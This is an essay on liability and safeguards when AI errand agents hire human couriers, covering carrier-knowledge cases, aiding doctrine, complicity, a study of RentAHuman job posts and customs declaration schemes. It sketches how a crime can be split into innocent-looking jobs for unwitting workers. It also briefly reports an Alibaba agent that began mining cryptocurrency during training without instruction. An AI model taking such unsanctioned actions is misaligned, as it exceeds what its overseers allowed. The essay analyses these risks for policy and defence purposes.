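Software makes more difference once the courier finds out. A human courier who sees the heroin and keeps driving becomes a second guilty person. The fear of that gives him a reason to stop. When an AI agent works out what is in the box and carries on, there may be no second guilty person at all. The woman was guilty already, and nobody can send the software to prison. (This is an inference from the two doctrines, which judges developed for human couriers.)

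### FedEx and the online pharmacies

In July 2014 federal prosecutors in San Francisco charged FedEx with distributing controlled substances and with conspiracy. They accused it of shipping pills for online pharmacies that didn't require valid prescriptions. FedEx faced a possible forfeiture of $820 million and a fine of up to $1.6 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *FedEx is charged with shipping illegal prescription drugs*.

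The accusations were largely about what FedEx knew. Prosecutors said that it had received at least six warnings since 2004 and had departed from its usual business practices to accommodate the pharmacies. They may have stressed the departure because the exception for carriers covers only the usual course of business. Drug Store News' *Justice Department charges FedEx illegally distributing pharmaceuticals without prescription* reports that, according to the indictment, employees had identified over 200 such accounts by July 2004. Pickoff-White's *FedEx Charged With Conspiracy to Deliver Illegal Prescription Drugs* (2014) notes that some workers had complained about delivering the packages.

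Prosecutors' most damaging allegation was that FedEx had set up special credit policies so that it wouldn't lose money if the police shut the pharmacies down, as Fortune's *FedEx charged with trafficking drugs for internet pharmacies* (2014) reported. FedEx replied that a shipping company can't check all its cargo or do the police's job for them. UPS had paid $40 million the year before to resolve similar allegations, but FedEx contested the charges.

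The trial began on a Monday in June 2016, before Judge Charles Breyer without a jury. The prosecutor said dozens of internal emails would show that FedEx had knowingly shipped for "shady, sneaky" pharmacies, according to FreightWaves. By that Friday, he had asked the judge to dismiss every charge.

Prosecutors didn't explain why they dropped the case. WGBH's *Justice Department Drops Charge That FedEx Shipped For Illegal Pharmacies* (2016) reported that Breyer called FedEx "factually innocent" and said the company had repeatedly asked the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to name customers who were shipping illegal drugs. Before the trial, FedEx's lawyers had said that two DEA officials were willing to testify in the company's favor. According to KROC-AM's *FedEx Drug Case Dismissed*, these officials regularly talked to the company and had never told it to stop shipping for any online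 pharmacy.

The prosecutors withdrew, so no court decided how much a carrier has to know. Breyer's remarks suggest that the weak point in their case was the difference between knowing that some online pharmacies were criminal and knowing which ones. If FedEx kept asking for names, willful blindness is also hard to argue, because the company was trying to find out which pharmacies were criminal. The credit policy is more ambiguous, because a company that prepares for its customers' arrest expects some of them to be criminals, but any business that extends credit will protect itself against customers who may suddenly disappear.

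### UPS and the cigarettes

New York had a stronger case against UPS, mostly because of a promise UPS had signed. By July 2010, taxes on a pack of cigarettes in New York City came to $6.86. Some sellers on Native American reservations advertised "tax-free" cigarettes and took orders by phone and online, including from people who owed the tax. Many refused to collect it, so the state turned to the companies delivering the cigarettes. A 2000 New York law forbids carriers to knowingly transport cigarettes to ordinary consumers. If the delivery goes to a home, the law presumes the carrier knew it was unauthorized.

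After a first investigation, UPS signed an agreement with the state in October 2005, and the state agreed not to sue. The Second Circuit's *New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2019) lists UPS's promises. Drivers and other staff would actively look for signs that a package contained cigarettes and alert management. UPS would build a database of cigarette sellers from the state's lists, internet searches and its own records, using words such as "smoke" and "tobacco". It would stop serving shippers who broke the rules and report them to the attorney general. It also promised to follow its internal cigarette policy, so the state could now enforce that policy.

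The agreement required UPS to audit a shipper whenever there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that the shipper might be sending cigarettes to consumers. This threshold is far lower than the one in Global-Tech, because it could be met even if nobody at UPS believed that the packages probably contained cigarettes. Each violation carried a $1,000 penalty, which UPS could avoid for a shipment within New York by showing that it neither knew nor had reason to know what the shipment was.

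In 2011 state tax agents seized packages of cigarettes at a UPS facility near Potsdam, New York. A second investigation followed, and the state and New York City sued UPS. After a two-week trial without a jury, Judge Katherine Forrest found that UPS had for years knowingly delivered tens of millions of untaxed cigarettes for seventeen distributors, according to the State of New York's *New York Brief in Opposition* (2020). She ordered UPS to pay $9.4 million in taxes and $237.6 million in penalties.

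The appeals court left all the findings of liability in place but raised the award for unpaid taxes and cut the penalties. Forrest had awarded only half of the unpaid taxes, which the court considered an error in UPS's favor. She had also penalized each violation under both the state law and a federal one, which the court held was an abuse of discretion. The total fell from $247 million to just under $100 million.

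UPS's agreement with New York also mattered for the federal penalties. Congress had exempted UPS from the federal rules and from state penalties, as long as it honored the agreement nationwide. In the Second Circuit's *State of New York v. United Parcel Service, Inc* (2019), the majority found that UPS had not done so. Judge Jacobs, dissenting in part, treated the exemption as critical.

By Breyer's account, FedEx had asked the authorities for names without success. UPS had sellers' names from the state, a duty to search for more and a written rule for when to investigate them. UPS also faced a civil suit, which is easier to win than a prosecution. A company that deploys errand agents could carry out much of this agreement cheaply, since software can search customer names for "tobacco" and compare them with a state's list. But a company that has promised to look can no longer defend itself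 by arguing that carriers normally don't have to.

### Serving customers you know to be criminals

UPS carried the cigarettes itself. A booking app or a model's developer would more likely be accused of helping, and since 2023 the Supreme Court has made such claims harder to win, at least in civil suits.

The Court's contrasting example is Direct Sales v. United States, a criminal case from 1943. Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy, supplied a small-town doctor named Tate with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so Tate was buying at least 300 times the normal amount. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court upheld its conviction.

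In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had aided ISIS by leaving its supporters' accounts up. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the companies had the same distant relationship with ISIS as with more than a billion other users and had given it no special treatment. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* summarizes the standard for aiding as conscious and culpable participation.

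Mexico failed with a similar claim against American gun manufacturers. In the opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints at length, Justice Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to Mexican traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold through independent distributors, and by Mexico's own account they treated rogue dealers like any others. Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant doesn't become liable for every criminal use of his goods, even if he knows that a fraction of his customers will misuse them. Failing to act rarely counts as aiding unless there is a separate duty to act. (UPS had exactly such a duty, under its agreement.)

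Cox v. Sony, decided in March 2026, goes further, because Cox, an internet provider, kept serving particular subscribers whom record companies had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, and the Supreme Court threw the verdict out. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider faces this kind of copyright liability only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that a particular subscriber will infringe isn't enough. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had closed off other theories of liability, including ordinary aiding and abetting, without good reason.

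Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects the decision to come up in disputes about AI systems that go wrong, but it is not a license for couriers. Justice Thomas relied partly on the fact that Congress usually makes liability for helping others break the law explicit, and the Copyright Act has no such provision. Federal criminal law does have a general provision on aiding. These cases also don't protect someone who commits the offense personally, so a courier who knows that a box contains heroin can't defend himself by saying that he treats all his boxes alike.

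Errand agents may also get less help from Taamneh than social networks did, because an agent tailors its help to each principal instead of offering everyone the same page. It plans the route, words the job posting, and finds a way around the principal's particular problem. If the woman mentions that the last courier asked too many questions, and the agent finds her one who won't, that looks much more like the special treatment in Direct Sales than like leaving an account up. No court seems to have considered the point, so this is only a guess about which precedent would fit.

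### Whose knowledge counts when the courier is software

A company has no mind, so the law judges what it knew by what the people who work for it knew. Under the standard American summary of agency law, a principal is generally taken to know what its agent knows if the fact matters to the agent's work, unless the agent is secretly acting against the principal. Courts also attribute employees' knowledge to companies in criminal cases, so it mattered what FedEx's staff had noticed about the pharmacies.

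Suppose an errand agent receives the message about the weightless amplifier, writes in its log that the principal's story is probably false, and completes the delivery. Nobody at the deployer reads the log. If the agent were an employee, the law would very likely treat the deployer as knowing what the agent knew. But it is hard to say that anyone held the belief that Global-Tech requires if the log is just an unread file.

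Under the second view, a company would count as knowing the facts if a driver complained to a manager, but not if an agent recorded them. That would give companies an unfortunate reason to replace people with software, which seems the strongest argument for attributing at least some of an agent's information to its deployer.

There are good reasons to be careful about treating an agent's log as proof of what the company knew. Language models mention many possibilities in passing, so if a log mentions drugs for one errand in fifty, the company could be counted as knowing about drugs in thousands of innocent boxes. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match what determined its action. And if every sentence in a log could become evidence of guilt, companies would probably keep shorter logs.

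Some scholars would avoid the question of what software believes. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that because AI systems have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards of behavior and put responsibility on the people and companies that use them. Desai and Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software because they worry it helps those who want to argue that software is or will be conscious. They instead treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals for engineers to meet.

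*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their principals tell them to, at least where the stakes are high. They want to avoid "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and indifferent to the law. They argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full legal personhood. Their proposal would address the lack of a second guilty person, since an agent that stops when it discovers heroin doesn't need the fear of prison to deter it.

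However, most of the offenses that matter to couriers contain the word "knowingly", so a developer building such an agent would still have to decide what counts as knowing. One workable substitute would be to ask whether the information the agent had used made a crime highly probable. Under this rule, the agent would carry the birthday present but would stop after the message about the amplifier unless the woman had a good explanation. (The rule adapts the Global-Tech test but drops its requirement of belief, because nobody can yet check reliably for belief in software.) This objective rule is stricter than the criminal law is on people. The strictness is easier to accept in a design standard than in a test for sending someone to prison, because a mistake usually only delays a parcel.

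### Complicity without a conviction

Most people would think badly of a courier who suspected he was delivering savings swindled from a retiree and continued because no prosecutor could prove what he knew. Philosophers have tried to explain why that is wrong, and their explanations can help us judge developers and deployers even if software itself can't be blameworthy.

In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) argues that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in what a group does together, however little difference each of them makes. His main example is the bombing of Dresden. So many planes took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, yet it would be strange to conclude that none of them was accountable for it. Kutz links each airman to the result because each intended to do his part in the raid.

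That works well for a driver who belongs to a smuggling ring. It is less clear whether it works for an ordinary courier, who intends to deliver parcels and does not want to contribute to a fraud, even if he knows he may be doing so.

Lepora and Goodin's account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) fits the courier better because it doesn't require a shared purpose. One of their cases is the aid organizations that supplied camps for Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where some of the killers had taken control. The organizations wanted to feed hungry people, but they knew that some of what they brought in was sustaining murderers. Lepora and Goodin think such a contribution can be complicit and still be the right thing to do, all things considered.

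On one account, complicity comes in degrees. It depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the helper contributes, and how responsible the helper is for contributing, which includes what the helper knew or should have known. Responsibility roughly multiplies the other factors, so a helper who couldn't have known bears no blame, however terrible the crime. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose increases the blame.

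A worker who carries the sealed box in good faith bears almost no responsibility. A deployer that has read forty complaints about an address and keeps delivering there is considerably more responsible, even if it wishes its customers were honest. The seriousness of the crime matters too, so a deployer has reason to take weak evidence of explosives more seriously than equally weak evidence of untaxed cigarettes. The Global-Tech test for criminal knowledge, however, is the same for explosives and cigarettes.

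### "Someone else would have carried it"

A courier who takes a suspicious job will often be right that another courier would have taken it if he had refused, but this hardly helps him in law. A person can aid a crime that would have happened anyway, and someone who knowingly possesses heroin is guilty no matter how many others were willing to carry it.

Kutz rejects the excuse that someone else would have carried the parcel almost by definition, since he doesn't make accountability depend on the difference a person makes. Lepora and Goodin reject it because they count a contribution if it could have been essential in some way the crime might have unfolded, even if a replacement was standing by. Otherwise, two couriers who were both willing to carry a bomb could each point to the other, and neither would be complicit.

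People who judge actions by their results will give more weight to the excuse that someone else would have carried the parcel anyway. If declining changes only who gets paid, it doesn't seem to help anyone. Bernard Williams gave a stronger version in 1973, in which a chemist is offered a job in weapons research and knows that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. Similarly, a careful courier might do less harm with a suspicious parcel than a careless one would, but only if he does something different with it, such as telling the police, rather than simply delivering it.

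The claim that someone else would carry the parcel anyway is also less certain than it sounds. A refusal delays the sender, and the next courier may ask questions too. If a few models run most AI errand services, the next courier may well be another copy of the same model in a different app, with the same training and much the same habits. A developer who decides how the model responds to suspicious errands is deciding for all the copies, and so can't excuse one copy by saying that another would have carried the parcel.

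## Errands split into pieces that each look innocent

Someone planning a crime can divide the work so that each helper sees an ordinary errand. A courier is then less likely to notice anything suspicious and refuse the job.

### How the division works

Suppose a man has stolen someone's card details and uses them to buy a laptop to resell. His agent orders the laptop from a shop for collection, then hires one worker to pick it up at the counter and another to carry the box across town the next day. The shop sees only a paid order, the first worker sees only an order number, and the second sees only a sealed box and two addresses. The card's owner will complain to the bank, but the bank has no record of either worker.

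Many red flags are mismatches between two facts, as in the export guidance's example of a small bakery that orders lasers. Dividing an errand leaves those facts with different people, so nobody can compare them. The man also hardly has to lie, because "collect this order from the counter" is a true description of the job.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of a bank robbery in which one worker rents a van and another drives it to a particular place. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker on RentAHuman, describes a stalker who wants to know someone's daily routine. One worker notes when the person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address they visit in the afternoon, and a third records which car is parked outside a house at night. Only the agent and the person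 instructing it see all three answers.

Criminals divided work among strangers long before software could help, but finding the strangers took time. The lawyer points out that an agent can write hundreds of small jobs in the time a person needs to write one email. An agent can also be given one of those jobs. If the man orders the laptop through one assistant and books the courier through another, each assistant sees only one of the two requests.

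Division alone is poor evidence of anything, though. A family moving house also rents a van from one company and hires strangers through another.

### Couriers who carried a piece

During the first COVID-19 lockdowns, police in Ireland, Malaysia, Spain and the United Kingdom identified delivery drivers who were transporting drugs, according to INTERPOL's *Dealers using food delivery services to transport drugs during COVID-19 lockdowns* (2020). INTERPOL warned its 194 member countries about the practice. Some of the couriers were criminals dressed as food delivery riders, including seven people whom Spanish police arrested. Others were real riders who knowingly carried drugs for money.

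A few riders did not know what they were carrying. One rider in Kuala Lumpur had an order for a single Indian flatbread, but the parcel weighed about 11 kilograms, so the rider called the police and asked them to inspect it. Splitting the errand failed to hide the problem here because the same person could see both the order and the weight. An agent dispatching that rider would have known about the flatbread but not the weight, unless the rider could report it.

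On March 25, 2024, Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver, went to a house in rural Ohio to collect a package. Fraudsters had been phoning William Brock, the 81-year-old farmer who lived there, and demanding $12,000 in cash. They reportedly told him that he and his family would die unless the driver called to say she had the money. Brock thought she was one of them and shot her six times. Authorities said she knew nothing about the fraudsters' calls (WOSU, *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver*, 2026).

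Brock claimed self-defense. A jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping on January 14, 2026, and a judge sentenced him on February 2 to 21 years to life, according to the Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026). His lawyer said he would appeal. The FBI was still investigating the fraudsters.

A courier's ignorance is a defense in criminal law, but Toland-Hall's ignorance put her in danger at Brock's door. She had no reason to turn the job down or wait in the car, and she was the only part of the fraud Brock could see.

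Ignorant helpers can also be blamed. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when an AI system causes harm, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, not the company. Krook sees a similar risk for hired workers, who may be the only people the police can find if nobody can trace the user.

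### What 303 job posts contained

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 jobs visible through RentAHuman's public interface on February 20, 2026. Account identifiers show that people or bots posted 204 of them through the website. Another 52 came through API keys, which let a program use the site directly, and 47 came through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

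Of the 303 posts, 99 (32.7%) came from programmatic channels, but that doesn't show how many jobs AI agents posted on their own initiative, because a person can use an API key and a bot can operate a web browser. Workers had even less evidence of whether an agent had posted a job, since the site's own data labeled the poster as "human" in 300 cases.

Two researchers separately marked each post as relevant to security or not, and then sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse. They disagreed about relevance on 24 posts, and treated a post as harmless if they couldn't settle the disagreement by discussing it. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.86 for relevance and 0.81 for class.

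| Class of abuse | Posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follow an account for $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Identity proxy | 4 | Attend job interviews as someone else |
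| Requests for login codes | 1 | Help with a one-time password |

Mehta and Deshkumar then tried seven simple screening rules. Some checked for keywords and others for signs such as a request to continue on WhatsApp or many low-paid openings for the same task. Together the rules flagged 52 posts, and only one was a false alarm.

This result is limited because the researchers wrote the rules after labeling the same 303 posts and never tested them on new ones. The numbers are also hard to reconcile, because the abusive posts total 35 across the classes but 51 in the screening test. Each of the seven rules checks one post at a time, so none would flag "collect this order from the counter".

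The labels are doubtful for deliveries. One agent posted a job to bring a cold soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 in the evening. Both coders marked this as security-relevant, presumably because it sent a stranger to a named person at a fixed time and place. But Krook quotes more of the post, which shows that the man is the agent's own user, "my human David", who is waiting for a Pepsi. The job was probably a stunt. Another post, for a worker to locate a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person, is more worrying because it could easily be one piece of the stalker's plan.

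Workers could do more than 90% of the jobs remotely, so the study provides little evidence about parcels. It covers two weeks just after the site opened, and more than half of the posts date from the first few days. Mehta and Deshkumar describe hypothetical crimes that combine the work of several workers, but they didn't find one in the data.

### Does anyone answer for the whole plan?

Krook argues that hiring unwitting workers leaves a gap in criminal responsibility. In his example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to register the company and organize its meetings. The workers don't know the scheme is a crime, so the law treats them as innocent agents. The user never wanted a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and nobody can prosecute the AI system.

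He considers five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds one in which the party is clearly liable, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party isn't liable. This tally exaggerates the gap in liability. Five of the 20 outcomes concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. One guilty person is also enough for a conviction, so a robbery leaves no gap if the user is guilty, even if the other three parties are innocent.

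The law on people who direct others covers that robbery well. The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) explains that the federal rule against causing a crime through someone else applies even when only one party is guilty. When Congress added the rule in 1948, the accompanying note referred to an "innocent agent or instrumentality", and "instrumentality" seems broad enough to include software. The man with the stolen card therefore gains no legal protection by dividing his errand, though he may be harder to catch.

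Krook accepts that a user who intends the crime is liable. His argument is stronger for the user who wanted only money, because that user didn't willfully cause a crime. This case has some basis in fact, as Krook mentions an agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that began mining cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. He also includes the user whom nobody can identify, but that is mostly a problem for investigators, as it was with the man who left the nitroglycerine at the pier and was never named.

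*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, agrees that gaps in liability are possible but says they aren't certain. It adds that nobody is liable for some harms caused by people either, so the question is whether a particular gap is unacceptable. The Law Gazette reports one speaker's view that the gap in civil claims is more theoretical than real, because somebody always decided to use the AI.

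To close the gap, Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable, without proof of a guilty mind, when the risk is common knowledge. Applying this to users has some appeal, since they chose the agent and gave it the goal. But it seems much too harsh on workers, who know the least and often can't tell whether software is hiring them. Krook also expects courts to develop a milder duty for workers to take reasonable care, for instance when an agent asks them to accept a huge transfer of money. That would be fairer, but how careful workers can be depends on the information the job gives them.

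### What to tell a hired courier

No court or statute appears to have settled what an agent must tell a person it hires. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that hiring people through a marketplace raises questions about worker consent and screening for prohibited tasks, but it calls the practice an emerging interface, not a general protocol. Mehta and Deshkumar want platforms to show whether a job came from software and to warn workers about risky kinds of tasks.

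The old carriage cases offer a firmer starting point. A shipper had to warn the carrier about dangerous goods, and an agent that sends a worker to fetch a box is in much the same position as a shipper. By that analogy (which is an inference, since the judges had no such agents in mind), a worker should learn the following before accepting the job:

- that an AI agent is hiring, and on whose behalf
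- what the principal said is in the box, and whether anyone has checked
- roughly how big and heavy it should be
- who will hand it over, and whether that person expects a courier
- anything odd the agent has noticed, along with the explanation it accepted
- how to reach a human, and that the worker will still be paid after stopping for a good reason

In Rosemond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that to be guilty, an accomplice must have known about the crime while he could still do something about it, "most notably, opt to walk away". A worker who learns the contents on the doorstep can still walk away, but may not be paid for the hour spent driving there.

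The worker doesn't need every detail. For a pregnancy test, "a small medical item, nothing hazardous, according to the sender" is enough to carry it safely. But whether CBD gummies are legal can depend on the place and the exact ingredients, so a worker would want to know both before setting out. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* includes CBD gummies among the delivery jobs on RentAHuman, at $75 an hour.

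None of this would have saved Toland-Hall if the fraudsters had lied to the agent, but a call to the house might have. An agent could ring the pick-up address and ask whether the person there had arranged for a driver and what the driver was collecting. Brock might have been too frightened to answer honestly, but a frightened or confused answer is a good reason not to send anyone. Giving the person at the door information about the courier is as important as telling the courier about the parcel.

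### Who could put the pieces together

An agent that divides a plan itself already has every piece, so it can consider what the jobs would achieve together before posting any of them. In the stalking example, this takes no memory or extra data, because the request includes the instruction to find out everything about someone's routine. This seems by far the easiest safeguard, and it fails only if the principal divides the plan.

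If the principal spreads the pieces over several days, the agent needs to remember earlier errands to connect them. It might then notice that a man is buying his third laptop in a week, each with a card in a different name, though he can avoid this by opening a second account. The same memory would also record an honest person's private life, including her prescriptions, her visits to a divorce lawyer and the addresses of her friends, who never agreed to be in it.

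The deployer's records would show separate accounts that send boxes to the same address, or complaints from customers who have never met. A marketplace can see similar patterns. On RentAHuman, one account posted 20 jobs under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. A worker who read only one of those posts would have noticed nothing. But speed and repeated wording are signs of automation, which honest agents also show.

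The deployer has to search everyone's errands to find such patterns, so even a low error rate affects many people. Mehta and Deshkumar's rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 posts that the pair had not counted as abusive. At that rate, a service handling a million innocent errands a day would raise about 4,000 false alarms. The true figure would probably be higher, because the rules were tested on the same posts they were written for.

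Krook notes that a crime could involve several companies' agents, such as Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Only records pooled between the companies would connect the pieces. Those records would also show who sends things to whom across a whole city, which raises much greater privacy problems than a single company's files. A mistake at one company could shut a customer out of all of them. The lawyer in JURIST experienced something like this when he registered on RentAHuman from Iran. Before he had applied for any jobs, the site told him they weren't available in his country.

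Companies could share much less than that, such as only the addresses where the police have confirmed a fraud. INTERPOL's warning about food riders shared even less, because it described how the criminals worked and contained no customer records. A similar notice that fraudsters were sending drivers to collect cash from older people would let every delivery company add a question to its pick-up call without looking at past errands. Such a notice would not help against a scheme that nobody had reported yet.

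## Identity checks and declarations of contents

A delivery company can learn something about a sealed box by checking who is sending it and asking the sender what is inside. Neither step requires opening the box or pooling records with competitors. Airlines, postal services and Chinese couriers already do this on an enormous scale, and auditors have examined how well some of these measures work.

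### Senders the airline already knows

American passenger airlines must run a known shipper program. The regulation, which FindLaw's *Known shipper program* reprints, requires an airline to determine a shipper's "validity and integrity", keep known shippers' cargo apart from everyone else's, and make sure that cargo is screened or inspected. The tests for validity and integrity are in each airline's security program, which isn't public. Freight forwarders that hand cargo to these airlines must also check shippers and separate their cargo, according to CustomsMobile. Like nearly any private sender, the woman with the sealed box would be an unknown shipper. The regulation requires the airline to handle her box separately but doesn't require it to turn her away.

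American law requires airlines to screen all cargo on passenger flights, even when they know the shipper. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) explained the main alternative in *Air Cargo Security Options* (2020). A shipper's cargo can skip the usual screening if the shipper becomes a certified facility, with government-approved controls over its premises. International standards similarly let governments choose, for all commercial flights, between screening cargo for explosives and securing it from the moment somebody packs it. A good reputation isn't enough for the exemption, which requires control over a building, its staff and everyone who handles the box afterward.

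The European version is the known consignor, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which is still in force in a version updated in January 2026. An official or an approved validator inspects the company's site before it gets the status. Europe used to have a weaker category, the account consignor, which freight agents could grant to their own customers. On the advice of the UN's civil aviation agency, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/815* (2017) stopped agents from adding new account consignors and ended the status by June 30, 2021. A freight agent that earns money from a customer is also a poor judge of whether to trust that customer, and a delivery app that grants trusted status to its best accounts would have the same problem.

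Smugglers can get around these schemes by using a trusted company's cargo, with or without its help. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, gives some idea of how often this happens in a different scheme, a U.S. Customs and Border Protection partnership in which companies that meet security standards get fewer inspections. From fiscal 2020 through 2024, 480 participants, about 4 percent of the total, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents, most often related to drugs. These made up only about 1 percent of all incidents, although participants accounted for over half of US imports by value in fiscal 2023.

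The comparison probably makes the scheme look more effective than it is. Officers inspect trusted cargo less, so they will find less in it, and careful companies may be more likely to join. GAO also found that CBP did nothing about one participant after an incident in 2021, and that the participant was involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. CBP's records of suspensions were too unreliable for GAO to use. A company that grants trusted status seems to need a rule for withdrawing it, preferably written before enforcing the rule could lose the company a valuable customer.

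### Descriptions sent ahead of the parcel

After the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress required private carriers to send customs a description of each foreign package in advance. It exempted the Postal Service, and the mail became drug traffickers' preferred route, as Federal News Network reported. The Synthetics Trafficking and Overdose Prevention (STOP) Act of 2018 ended that exemption in law, though perhaps not in practice.

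The customs regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, requires the data to include the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, a detailed description of the contents, the quantity, the weight and the declared value. The sender's phone number or email is optional. According to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Implementing Advance Electronic Data* (2023), the foreign postal service supplies the data, the US Postal Service forwards it, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses it to identify suspicious packages before they arrive. CBP must have the data before the mail is loaded onto the plane or ship. If the data doesn't arrive, the Postal Service must refuse the shipment unless the agencies agree on another remedy, such as seizing the shipment or having the data corrected.

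A sender can evade these checks with a false description, and the data is useful only if somebody acts on it. Government Executive (2019) reported that in 2018 the Postal Service had data on 57% of foreign packages and failed to hold 12% of the packages that Customs and Border Protection had flagged, down from a third in 2016.

By 2022, only 5% of international mail came from countries that weren't complying, but a later audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found much else wrong. Government Executive's *DHS, USPS failing in their requirements to screen for opioids* (2023) describes the findings:

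- The data was often inaccurate, and neither CBP nor the Postal Service did much to check it. CBP officials thought the Postal Service was better placed to do so.
- Two of the nine international mail facilities placed no holds at all between 2019 and 2021. Another examined only slightly more than half of the packages it was supposed to pull.
- CBP excused countries from sending data 148 times in 2021 and 128 times in 2022, without recording why. Some of them had been among the top senders of seized mail, and nobody told the mail facilities which countries had waivers.

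CBP called parts of the report inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to train its staff better and put named officials in charge.

It is unclear whether the law kept drugs out of the mail. Seizures of synthetic opioids in the mail were 71% below their 2018 level in 2019 and 93% below it in 2020. Government Executive gives the law much of the credit, but the full requirement only took effect in January 2021. China also banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in May 2019, which could explain part of the fall. And since a seizure requires a search, fewer seizures can mean fewer drugs or less searching. At least some traffickers probably changed their route, because officials were meanwhile finding more fentanyl at the southwest border, and about 97% of the interdictions in the mail were in domestic post, where the law requires no such data.

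A newer American rule requires better information, but not until after the parcel arrives. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026) ended duty-free treatment for most mailed goods worth up to $800. Under a new process for eligible mail worth up to $2,500, the goods' owner or buyer, or a licensed customs broker, emails CBP a spreadsheet with a description of the goods, their origin and their tariff code. The filer must also have a bond, a financial guarantee that CBP can claim against if the filer breaks the rules. The spreadsheet is due on the seventh of the month after the parcel arrives. If a parcel arrives on April 15, the deadline is May 7, and the recipient may have been using the contents for weeks by then. That is soon enough to collect duty, but CBP still depends on the advance data to stop a dangerous parcel.

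The European Union's Import Control System 2 (ICS2) has applied to postal and express parcels arriving by air since 2021. Postal operators and carriers send customs a description of the goods and the parties before loading, and customs can ask for more information, require screening or order the carrier not to load the parcel. *STOP Act 2.0* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would end the power to excuse countries and increase the penalty for lying about where a package comes from.

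### China's three checks

Chinese rules combine an identity check, an inspection and a scan. The Ministry of Transport's 2018 measures on real-name posting (*邮件快件实名收寄管理办法*) require couriers to ask the sender for a valid identity document, check it and record the details. Acceptable documents include a Chinese identity card, a military card, the travel and residence permits of people from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and a foreign passport.

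The courier also inspects the goods when accepting them. The Chinese government's *邮件快件收寄验视规定（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2015), a draft revision of the inspection rules, defines this as checking the goods against the lists of banned and restricted items and against what the sender wrote on the waybill. The same draft makes whoever accepts a parcel responsible for it, whereas the American rule lets a carrier rely on the shipper's word. A later draft from China's Ministry of Transport adds machine screening, in practice by X-ray, and requires the company that owns a courier brand to manage all three checks for every firm using its name. A courier must turn away a sender who refuses to show identification or allow the inspection.

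These checks remain part of the system. China's State Council revised its express-delivery regulations, effective June 1, 2025, but much of the revision concerns packaging (*国务院关于修改《快递暂行条例》的决定*, 2025).

Of the schemes described here, only China's has someone routinely compare the declaration with the goods while the sender is still standing there. That ought to make it much the strongest against forgotten batteries. The rules don't reveal how often couriers really do it, though, and the numbers invite doubt. Zhao and Dai (2026), in *我国人均年快递使用量增长到141件*, reported that Chinese people used an average of 141 express parcels each in 2025, up from 59 in 2020. For 1.4 billion people that is more than 500 million parcels a day. Looking into each for thirty seconds would take about 4.5 million working hours daily, so it would be surprising if every courier did it properly. (The arithmetic is an illustration,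 not an estimate of what couriers do.)

### The parcels from Vilnius

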